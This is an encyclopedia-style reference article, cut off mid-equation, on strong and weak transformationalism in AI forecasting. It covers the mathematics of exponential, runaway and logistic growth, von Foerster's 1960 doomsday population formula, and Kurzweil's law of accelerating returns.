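# Strong and weak transformationalism: exponential technological growth as a premise in AI forecasting

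## What strong and weak transformationalists claim

Transformationalism is the expectation that continued development of artificial intelligence will change human society profoundly. The name comes from *Making AI Inevitable*, by Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University. Few of the people it describes use it for themselves. Fisher and Severini use "skeptics" for people who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Transformationalists disagree about almost everything else, including when the change will come, which technical route will bring it, and whether anyone should want it.

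Public debate about AI usually starts with whether a transformation of society would be desirable. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, and many of the field's best-known researchers signed it. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warning as grounds for international action. Fisher and Severini object that Guterres took the signatories to speak for experts in general, and so skipped the question of whether AI will transform society at all. That question is separate from whether the result would be good, and it comes first because a transformation has to happen to be good or bad. Someone who expects AI to end most disease and someone who expects it to end humanity both assume a transformation, while someone who expects AI to become a useful office tool disagrees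 with both.

### The vocabulary of the debate

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles roughly every two years. It is the standard example of exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant percentage per period and so always takes the same time to double. Much transformationalist argument starts from this trend. Fisher and Severini find that both Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took it as a template for technology in general.

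A singularity, in this literature, is a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast for human affairs to continue as before. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had described accelerating progress in roughly these terms. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) tied the idea to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of the term, including accelerating change, a horizon past which prediction fails, and the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow.

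An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, each round making the next one faster. The statistician I. J. Good first made the argument in the 1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In their account, AI systems first enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They expect the loop to close through software first, because researchers can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips have to wait for factories.

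Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the least settled of these terms. Fisher and Severini use it loosely, for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The companies that hope to build AGI define it differently. Among the definitions in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), OpenAI's requires autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, Google's requires AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman describes a common understanding that AGI must match people at all tasks. The standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is the versatility and proficiency of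 a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prefer a profile to a single threshold. They list ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and propose to score a system on each by the share of a human sample that it beats.

Because AGI is defined so loosely, it can arrive, by somebody's definition, without transforming anything. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman said of AGI "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that it had arrived. Neither man specified a test, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out a few days later that there is no generally accepted one. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, puts the date years earlier, at the first large language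 models. He argues that generality and level of intelligence are different dimensions, so an early language model could be general but barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. On that view the world has had AGI for some time and the transformationalists' prediction is still open. The prediction should therefore be about what AI does to society, and the arrival of a system that deserves the label can't settle it.

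### Four camps

*Making AI Inevitable* starts its classification with Vinge, who named three mechanisms that would carry humanity past its present condition: a constant acceleration of technological progress, an eventual intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. Fisher and Severini read him as claiming that these are enough to make a radical transformation inevitable, and they call that view strong transformationalism. They also count Kurzweil, Suleyman and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman as strong transformationalists. Their weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who replied to Vinge in 2009 that the transformation is likely but that nobody can guarantee it in advance.

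Skeptics can also be weak or strong. The forecaster Theodore Modis is a weak skeptic because he is willing to project technology over the long run but thinks the transformationalists have picked the wrong curve, since growth under competition tends to level off. The philosopher Margaret Boden is a strong skeptic because she doubts that long-range predictions of this kind are worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years, is also a strong skeptic. So is John Searle, but his reason is different. He argues that intelligence depends on biology and that a machine therefore cannot have it.

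Fisher and Severini say that the variants depend on tolerance for "epistemic risk", which is roughly a readiness to assert things that the evidence cannot settle, so they don't form a scale from fervent belief to fervent disbelief. Kurzweil has a great deal of this tolerance and Boden has very little, yet they call both strong. Searle, who claims to know that a certain kind of machine is impossible, seems to have about as much of it as Kurzweil. On the skeptical side, "strong" therefore covers both people who say they know the answer is no and people who say that nobody can know. The two groups need different replies, because evidence that machines can think would count against Searle's position, while Boden could accept it and still refuse to forecast.

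*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sorts people differently from Fisher and Severini, using three archetypes. Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of current systems, with AI helping in the research, to reach AGI as early as the late 2020s. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning needs further ideas first. Economic skeptics may accept either timetable but doubt that the economy will follow quickly, and expect its transformation in the 2040s or later. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and a transformed economy by 2050 would therefore be a skeptic. Fisher and Severini would class the same person as a transformationalist, probably a weak one, because they sort people by whether they expect profound change and how sure they think anyone can be of it, regardless of when they expect it.

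### Two claims inside one word

Officially, strong and weak transformationalists differ over how sure anyone can be. But when Fisher and Severini describe what a strong transformationalist such as Suleyman believes, they mostly describe what will happen, including the shape and speed of the growth. On this account, the exponential growth of computer hardware points to exponential growth in technology as a whole, the pattern will continue indefinitely, and the result will be runaway growth that people can barely understand and will find almost impossible to control. Only the word "inevitable", which they attach to the result, expresses certainty, and a person could believe the rest at 40% confidence.

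Their conclusion changes the definitions again, so that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon has to argue that technology will continue to progress exponentially, and the strongest transformationalists merely add that they are absolutely sure. This makes exponential growth a premise of the weak position too, which seems wrong. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays at a constant level *X* and machine intelligence rises linearly, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*. The machine overtakes people at *t* = (*X* − *a*)/*b*. Nothing in the model accelerates, but the overtaking may still look like a sudden leap to people watching, because we are poor at noticing differences between one less-than-human level of intelligence and another. The model is a toy, but it shows that a historic change does not require exponential growth.

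So "strong" combines a claim about certainty, that the transformation is inevitable rather than likely, with a claim about content, that it will be runaway exponential growth rather than a large change that arrives eventually by whatever path. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) draws a related distinction between the direction in which AI is heading and its speed and scale, and argues that the best skeptical arguments apply only to speed and scale. His distinction divides the content of the forecast and doesn't address its certainty, although he does insist that skeptics must allow that the other side may be right.

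The content claim also blurs the difference between exponential and runaway growth. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. In runaway growth the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", and people still confuse the two. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, and gave them a definition in which each generation of AI builds the next "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But if each round is both faster and better than the last, the growth rate rises, and growth is faster than exponential. All but two of the 25 were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as though it followed naturally from automating AI research,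 though they differed widely over when it would happen and how quickly. The definition makes it hard to tell which kind of growth they were discussing.

Crossing certainty with content gives four positions.

*The two senses of "strong" (this reference's own analysis; Fisher and Severini draw no such table)*

| | Certain | Likely or possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential growth that becomes runaway change** | Strong in both senses: Kurzweil and Suleyman, as Fisher and Severini read them | Strong in content only: Chan and colleagues |
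| **Large change eventually, on no fixed growth curve** | Strong in certainty only: someone sure that AI will be another electricity | Weak in both senses: Bostrom's reply to Vinge |

The full strong position, in the top left cell, is that technology grows exponentially, will continue to do so, and must therefore bring runaway change. The full weak position, in the bottom right, is that profound long-term change is likely, without a commitment to any particular growth curve.

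Vinge himself fits the top left less well than his reputation suggests. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", but shortly before that he allowed that it may not happen at all. A single neuron might compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 could have been as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress might then flatten out, because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complicated chips. Vinge was sure that competition would drive people to bring about the singularity if it was possible, and he was confident, but not certain, that it was possible.

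### Two hard cases

Someone who gives runaway growth a 50% chance is a weak transformationalist by the official definition, since the claim is only about likelihood. The label fits poorly, because the upheaval in question is the same one that Kurzweil regards as destiny, and a government that believed in even odds would presumably prepare for it in much the same way as one that felt sure. The other 50% also matters. If it goes to slow but large change, the person is nearly certain of a transformation and unsure only of its form. If it goes to stagnation, even calling a transformation "likely" is a stretch.

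Chan and colleagues belong in or near this cell; the placement is inexact because they put no number on the whole scenario. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They call the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they list what could stop one: diminishing returns to research, a shortage of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months however clever the researchers are. They still want governments to treat preparation as an urgent priority. Calling this position "weak" because they express uncertainty would miss most of what they are saying.

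Someone could be certain that AI will change society profoundly and also certain that the change will take most of a century. A test based on certainty would classify this person as a strong transformationalist, even though their belief uses no part of the argument for the strong position. Showing that technology does not grow exponentially would not weaken that belief.

The closest match to this view in the current debate is the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as both "normal" and transformative technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of change in society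 depends on how fast people and organizations can adapt. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and somebody has to work out how to make trials faster before patients see the benefit. They don't claim certainty, so they belong somewhere along the bottom row, probably toward the right. They side with the transformationalists on whether AI will transform society, although readers often group them with the skeptics. Their disagreement is with the positions in the top row.

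The two cases are distinct because different evidence bears on each. Data on growth rates can move a person up or down the table, but moving from left to right takes an argument about how much anyone can know about the distant future.

### The arguments as premises

The strong argument has five premises. The first four follow Fisher and Severini's summary of Suleyman, and the fifth draws mainly on Vinge.

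1. Computing hardware has grown exponentially.
2. Technology as a whole does the same.
3. The pattern will continue.
4. Exponential growth becomes runaway change.
5. Nothing people do will prevent it.

These claims differ in kind. The exponential growth of hardware is well documented. The claim that technology as a whole has grown exponentially is a generalization from one industry to all of them, and Kurzweil has tried hardest to justify it. The step from exponential to runaway growth is partly a question of mathematics, since a quantity can grow at a steady 2% a year for centuries without its growth becoming runaway. Fisher and Severini maintain that the disagreement between the camps is fundamentally philosophical, and that the questions dividing them are not open to scientific proof. But the dispute looks only partly philosophical when the claims are considered separately. Their point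 is strongest against the claims that the pattern will continue and that nobody will interrupt it.

Those two claims also depend on each other. According to Fisher and Severini, Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as inherent in technology, and at other times explains it by demand, falling production costs and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. If growth comes from demand and incentives rather than from the nature of technology, it will last only as long as they do, and a government might end it by taxing or banning the right things. Vinge's argument from competition addresses that possibility. He argues that every advance in automation brings economic, military and even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

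The argument makes its conclusion certain only if all five premises are certain. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with a 59% chance of the conclusion (0.9⁵). That is still a startling thing to believe, but it moves the person from the left column of the table to the right without their rejecting any premise.

The failure of a premise would not show that runaway change is impossible, either. Chan and colleagues describe a route to it through software alone, which requires AI to take over enough of AI research and that research to keep producing improvements. It doesn't require technology as a whole to grow exponentially, or chips to keep improving at their old pace. A critic who refuted Kurzweil's history of technology would remove one reason for thinking runaway change inevitable, but would not rule out this route.

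The weak argument needs only two premises, which are the conditions that Bostrom set in his reply to Vinge:

1. Current trends in technological development broadly continue.
2. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is technically feasible.

Bostrom thinks both premises of the weak argument probably hold, though neither is guaranteed. The weak argument seems to assume much less than the strong one, but how much less depends on the word "broadly". If it means that exponential trends continue, the first weak premise contains most of the strong argument at a lower level of confidence, and an objection to exponential growth damages both positions. If it means only that research keeps producing better machines, with no collapse or permanent halt, the premise doesn't assume any particular growth curve, and weak transformationalism is a separate position only on this reading.

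Fisher and Severini present Bostrom's conditions as necessary for the transformation, but that doesn't make them sufficient. Even if superintelligence is feasible, somebody has to build it, and society has to adopt it widely enough to change how people live. Searle's doubts about machine intelligence challenge its feasibility. The clinical trials in Kapoor and colleagues' example illustrate a later obstacle, when a machine can already do the work but society has not yet made the changes needed to let it.

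## Exponential, runaway and levelling growth

The strong argument's fourth premise is that exponential growth becomes runaway change. One equation covers both kinds of growth:

dx/dt = k·x^p

The left side is the speed at which a quantity *x* grows, *k* is a positive constant, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly growth depends on the existing amount. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^(p−1).

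When *p* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as *x* gets bigger. With *p* = 0, the quantity gains the same amount every year, and with *p* = 0.5, it eventually grows with the square of time. Neither case has a ceiling, so a falling percentage growth rate does not prove that a quantity has one.

When *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential at the rate *k*. The solution is x = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting amount, and the doubling time is 0.693/k.

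When *p* is above 1, the percentage rate rises with size, and the solution reaches infinity after a time

t* = 1 / ((p − 1)·r)

where *r* is the growth rate at the start. (Strictly, *r* is the continuously compounded rate, which is 2.96% for growth of 3% a year.)

An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles its output in about 23 years and multiplies it about 19-fold in a century. The world economy has grown at roughly that rate for decades without being called a singularity. With other exponents, an economy that starts at 3% growth ends up with very different levels of output.

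*How many times over a quantity multiplies if it starts out growing at 3% a year*

| Exponent *p* | After 30 years | After 60 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 78 | infinite at year 68 |
| 2 | 8.8 | infinite at year 34 | |

After 30 years the first three rows are still close enough that poor data can hide the difference, but after another 30 years they are far apart. The size of the exponent also matters a great deal. At *p* = 1.01 growth is technically runaway, but starting from 3% growth, it would take about 3,400 years to reach infinity. Anyone who predicts runaway growth within a lifetime must therefore argue for either an exponent well above 1 or very fast initial growth.

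With *p* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the next ones take 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. The tenth doubling, which completes a thousandfold increase, ends about a week before the 20 years are up. Doubling times can also shrink without adding up to a finite total. If they are 10 years divided by one, two, three, four and so on, giving 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 years, the total grows without limit and the quantity is finite at every date. This is still runaway growth, because the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Through the third doubling, the timing in the two cases differs by less than a year.

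No physical quantity becomes infinite, so an equation with *p* above 1 has to fail before the date when it predicts infinity. This refutes only the last stretch of the curve, though people sometimes treat it as a refutation of runaway growth altogether. In the bottom row of the table, the quantity is already doubling at a rate of once a year by the time it has grown about 23-fold. An economy 23 times its present size is physically possible, and steady 3% growth would produce one in a little over a century. A skeptic therefore needs a reason why the feedback would stop early.

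Transformationalists need to explain why the feedback would exist. A long record of exponential growth is, if anything, evidence that size has not been raising the percentage growth rate. Something new would have to start raising it, and the usual candidate is AI that speeds up AI research.

### Curves that level off

Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician of the 19th century, argued that exponential growth must slow down as resources run out. His equation is the logistic:

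dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/M)

*M* is the ceiling. While *x* is tiny compared with *M*, the bracket is nearly 1 and growth is exponential. As *x* approaches *M*, the bracket goes to zero and growth stops, which produces the S-curve.

A logistic curve falls below the exponential that matches its start by a percentage exactly equal to the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. At half its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. A quantity that starts at a thousandth of its ceiling doubles between six and seven times before the gap reaches 10%, and an exponential fitted to its growth up to that point will match the data very closely.

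Estimating the ceiling from early data is just as hard. Suppose a quantity would grow at 3% a year without a ceiling. If it now stands at a tenth of its ceiling, it grows at 2.7%, and if it stands at a hundredth, it grows at 2.97%. To tell whether it can still rise tenfold or a hundredfold, a forecaster would have to know the initial growth rate and measure the current one to within a fraction of a percentage point. Modis and Kurzweil can therefore fit different curves to the same historical data.

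Skeptics are probably right that every exponential in a physical quantity is the first half of an S-curve, but this is a weaker objection than it sounds because it doesn't show how high the limit is. A limit a thousand times above the present level would hardly slow growth for several doublings, and those may be the only doublings a government or company cares about.

### Knees and units

An exponential curve has no "knee" where a long flat stretch gives way to a steep climb, though popular accounts of technology often place the present at one. Its value grows by the same factor over any two periods of equal length, so every stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of every other stretch of the same length. The apparent bend comes from the chart's axes. If the top of the chart is the latest value, the latest doubling always takes up half the height, so readers of a chart ending in 1900 and readers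 of one ending in 2100 would both see themselves at the turning point. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that an exponential has no special moment in time, whereas growth toward infinity at a fixed date does. On such a runaway curve, the present can be a special time because less time remains before that date.

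The shape of a growth curve also depends on the unit. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, and other conversions produce other shapes. In chess's Elo rating system, for example, every 400 rating points of advantage multiply a player's expected odds by ten. If a program gains 50 rating points a year on a fixed opponent, its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds grow exponentially, by about a third every year. Its expected share of the game points follows a logistic curve, which levels off towards 100%. All three curves describe the same improvement, and none is more correct than the others.

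A claim that technology grows exponentially is therefore incomplete without a unit of measurement. Unlike people or transistors, intelligence and technology as a whole have no obvious unit to count, so an argument about the shape of their growth can easily become an argument about which scale to use. A claim that growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends slightly less on the choice of scale, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite. It would still fail on a bounded scale, such as a test score out of 100.

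The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest forecasts of this kind in "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of his autobiography that he dated 1904. He used coal to measure progress and estimated that the useful power the world drew from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, which is exponential growth of about 7% a year. Power growing at that rate would still be finite in 2000, but Adams concluded that Americans who lived to see that year would know how to control unlimited power.

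In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams switched to a shrinking series, in which the length of each phase of history is the square root of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, gave an electric phase of about 17 years and then a final one of about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams noted that if the mechanical phase ran for another hundred years, the final one would last until about 2025. But the rule gives different dates depending on the unit of time. If the 300 years are counted as 3,600 months, the electric phase lasts 60 months and ends in 1905. If they are counted as three centuries, it lasts 1.73 centuries and ends in 2073.

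### The doomsday formula

The best-known runaway curve based on real data is for world population. In the *Science* article *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and cybernetician at the University of Illinois, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

Von Foerster and colleagues started from the standard view in population biology, which leads to logistic growth. Individuals compete for food and space, so each has fewer surviving offspring as the population grows. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes behave in roughly this way. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions. In the limit, they argued, humanity becomes a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition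 plays better. They therefore modelled births minus deaths per person as increasing with some power of population size, and estimated that power from the data.

The data were 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* the year. In terms of the general growth equation this is *p* = 2.01, so the percentage growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, and each doubling takes about half of the time left until doomsday. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was 7%. They also worked out what earlier rulers could have done with the formula and the figures of their own day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of the right date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

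*World population in billions, by the 1960 formula and in fact (formula values calculated for the start of each year; actual figures rounded from UN estimates)*

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades, world population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists the follow-ups in *Science*, including a 1975 piece in which James Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target and Umpleby's own 1987 piece, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In an interview with Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the historian Alan MacEachern says population fell behind the formula around 1993. By the start of 2026, the formula predicted about 205 billion people.

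The formula succeeded for thirty-odd years, but the test was easy because population changes slowly. Any formula with about the right level and growth rate in 1960 would have looked accurate for a generation. Plain exponential growth from 3 billion at 1.8% a year, roughly the rate at the time, gives 6.1 billion for 2000, closer than the formula came, and 8.7 billion for 2020. Most of the evidence that people took as support for runaway growth after 1960 supported an ordinary exponential just as well.

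The forecast also extrapolated further than it seemed to. Von Foerster and colleagues remarked that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, which is correct in years. But their curve doubles not quite five times between the year 0 and 1960, and then six more times by the year before doomsday, so more than half of the growth, measured in doublings, lay beyond their data. The agreement between Charlemagne's date and Napoleon's doesn't make the extrapolation more reliable, since both men would have been projecting the same feedback and neither could have known when it would stop.

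### Why it failed, and whether anyone believed it

The formula was bound to fail eventually, because it required the world's population to grow by 4% a year in 2002, a rate that very few countries have ever sustained through births alone, and by 10% a year in 2017, which is more than human reproduction allows. It failed much earlier because people had fewer children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the original article came out. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *News just in*, reports that births fell from 32 per thousand people in 1960 to 16 today, and that the average woman now has 2.2 children, down from five.

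Hart also lists the doublings of the world's population, which reached 1 billion in 1805, 2 billion in 1926, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022. The last two doublings took 48 years each, and she jokes that humanity has slowed down to "merely exponential growth". The match is partly a coincidence, because the growth rate climbed to more than 2% a year in the 1960s and has since dropped below 1%. An exponential curve fitted to the last three milestones would miss both the rise and the fall in the growth rate.

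The link between technology and births failed. Until the 20th century, better farming and medicine let more children survive, so more people grew up to be inventors. Technology kept improving after 1960, but richer people stopped using the gains to raise larger families. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation, but the last part of the article discusses this possibility. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. Birth rates did halve, mostly without such controls.

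The date was certainly a joke. The decimal in 2026.87 works out at 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. In 1960, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention for a warning. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes the resulting coverage in newspapers and magazines around the world.

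It is less clear how much of the forecast was a joke. The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at it in *Science* this year, in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall credits von Foerster's article with an innovation in modelling and some successful predictions, but notes that it ultimately failed. Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the article with him, objects that this misses how tongue-in-cheek the article was. He thinks its larger point was that projecting the past forward will fail for any system that can adapt and regulate itself.

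Rocha's reading is persuasive about the infinity but fits less well with the rest of the article. There, von Foerster and colleagues project the past forward, concluding "with considerable confidence" that technology would feed everyone for at least three more generations because it had done so for a hundred. They seem to have believed in the mechanism and the trend, and to have offered the infinity as a reason to do something about them. A forecast offered as a warning can fail because people heed it, but there is little sign that this one had that effect.

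### Longer records of population and output

Von Foerster and colleagues explained their curve only loosely, in terms of coalitions. The economist Michael Kremer gave a proper model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises to the level that technology can support. Population then grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own size, which is the growth equation with *p* = 2, almost the same exponent as in the 1960 fit.

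Kremer compared this with estimates that reach back a million years, and found that growth rates rose roughly in step with population for most of that time. In the fuller version of the model, people who become rich enough have fewer children, so the feedback stops before population becomes infinite. The model can therefore explain both why the curve rose and why the rise ended, which the 1960 formula could not.

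He also tested this without a time series. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people mean more inventions, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when contact resumed around 1500. Their order by size does match their order by technology, and the population of Flinders Island had died out. But there are only five cases, and larger landmasses also offer more plants and animals to domesticate.

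David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, studied economic output rather than population. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted a growth equation with random shocks to estimates of gross world product going back 12,000 years. The exponent was about 1.5, well above 1, and the median date for output to become infinite was 2047. Roodman did not take infinity literally, since the model omits resources that could run out, but he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the result. His curve fits the last half-century badly. Runaway growth should have sped up, but world output has grown more slowly since the 1970s than in the decades before.

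The most serious objection to this work is that the early figures are poor. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, makes this objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE, and scholars' estimates for such dates differ severalfold. Figures for ancient output are mostly population multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence, so they aren't independent evidence. Garfinkel argues that a few roughly exponential eras with an abrupt jump at the Industrial Revolution would fit the reliable evidence about as well as a single runaway curve.

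The difference between these readings matters for forecasting. If a single feedback has driven growth since the Stone Age, the slow growth since the 1970s could be a pause in a very old pattern. If history consists of separate eras, the past is a much weaker guide to whether or when another jump will come.

Estimates of ancient population are uncertain. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people, while Yakovenko's fit to modern reconstructions gives about 190 million. The formula was within 7% of its data in 1960, but its figure for the year 1 is now off by a factor of two because historians have revised their estimates.

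Yakovenko's analysis supports Garfinkel on the main point. He plotted one divided by the population, which turns growth with *p* = 2 into a straight line falling to zero. The points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030, a few years after von Foerster's date. The points before 1700 don't follow it. Growth was roughly exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years, and then sped up gently. If that older pattern had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and finds that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. His older phases rest on the same kind of reconstruction that Garfinkel distrusts, but the break around 1700 is large, with growth suddenly about four times as fast for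 a population of the same size.

After 2000 the plotted points bend away from zero. To describe the bend, Yakovenko replaces the time left until the infinite date with a quantity that can never quite reach zero:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

*C* is a constant from the fit. The formula replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. It is symmetrical, so the population falls afterward as fast as it rose, to about 5.8 billion in 2062. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, reports that the population was already around 8.3 billion in October, according to UN data. This does not refute Yakovenko, who used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

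The predicted decline is much harder to accept. Losing 2.4 billion people in 32 years means an average of 75 million more deaths than births a year. About 60 million people die each year, so births would have to nearly stop or deaths would have to rise enormously. Hart cites projections of a peak near 10.3 billion toward the end of the century. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a formula that shows the same runaway growth in the past but then levels off and never declines. Yakovenko rejects it because it would put the fastest growth in 2030, and growth has been slowing for decades. But his own evidence for a steep decline is a few years of slower growth and his choice of function, and such a recent bend in the curve is compatible with a collapse, a plateau or another 2 billion people.

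## Kurzweil's case that technology as a whole grows exponentially

The strong argument's second premise is that technology as a whole grows exponentially. It relies on engineers being able to switch to a new technology when they have got all they can out of an old one, as with the switch from steam to electric motors. Population growth has no such substitute, so it has to slow when births do. Kurzweil has defended the premise at the greatest length, though the idea is older than his defence.

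### Acceleration before Kurzweil

Fisher and Severini quote Ulam's recollection that von Neumann spoke of technological progress that "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity". Von Neumann made the remark in conversation, without giving data or a mechanism. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) thinks the wording strongly suggests an illusion.

Vinge first used the idea in print in a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the result to the centre of a black hole. He gave no growth law. By 1993 he was calling the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the century, and he expected an intelligence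 explosion to add to that acceleration.

Kurzweil's law is meant to explain why technology would have been accelerating for centuries, and why it would keep accelerating until machines are intelligent enough to start an intelligence explosion. The explosion itself can't explain this earlier acceleration, because it can only begin once such machines exist.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues roughly as follows.

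1. The tools from one stage of progress help people to build the next, so progress speeds up. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones.
2. Any particular method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and levels off as it runs out of potential.
3. As it levels off, a new method takes over.
4. The succession as a whole grows exponentially, even though every method in it levels off.
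5. Success attracts more money, so the percentage growth rate itself rises.

Kurzweil's main evidence comes from computing. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from the 20th century. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the next paradigm, so the end of Moore's law would not by itself be evidence against his argument.

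He also gives a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these give

dW/dt = a·W

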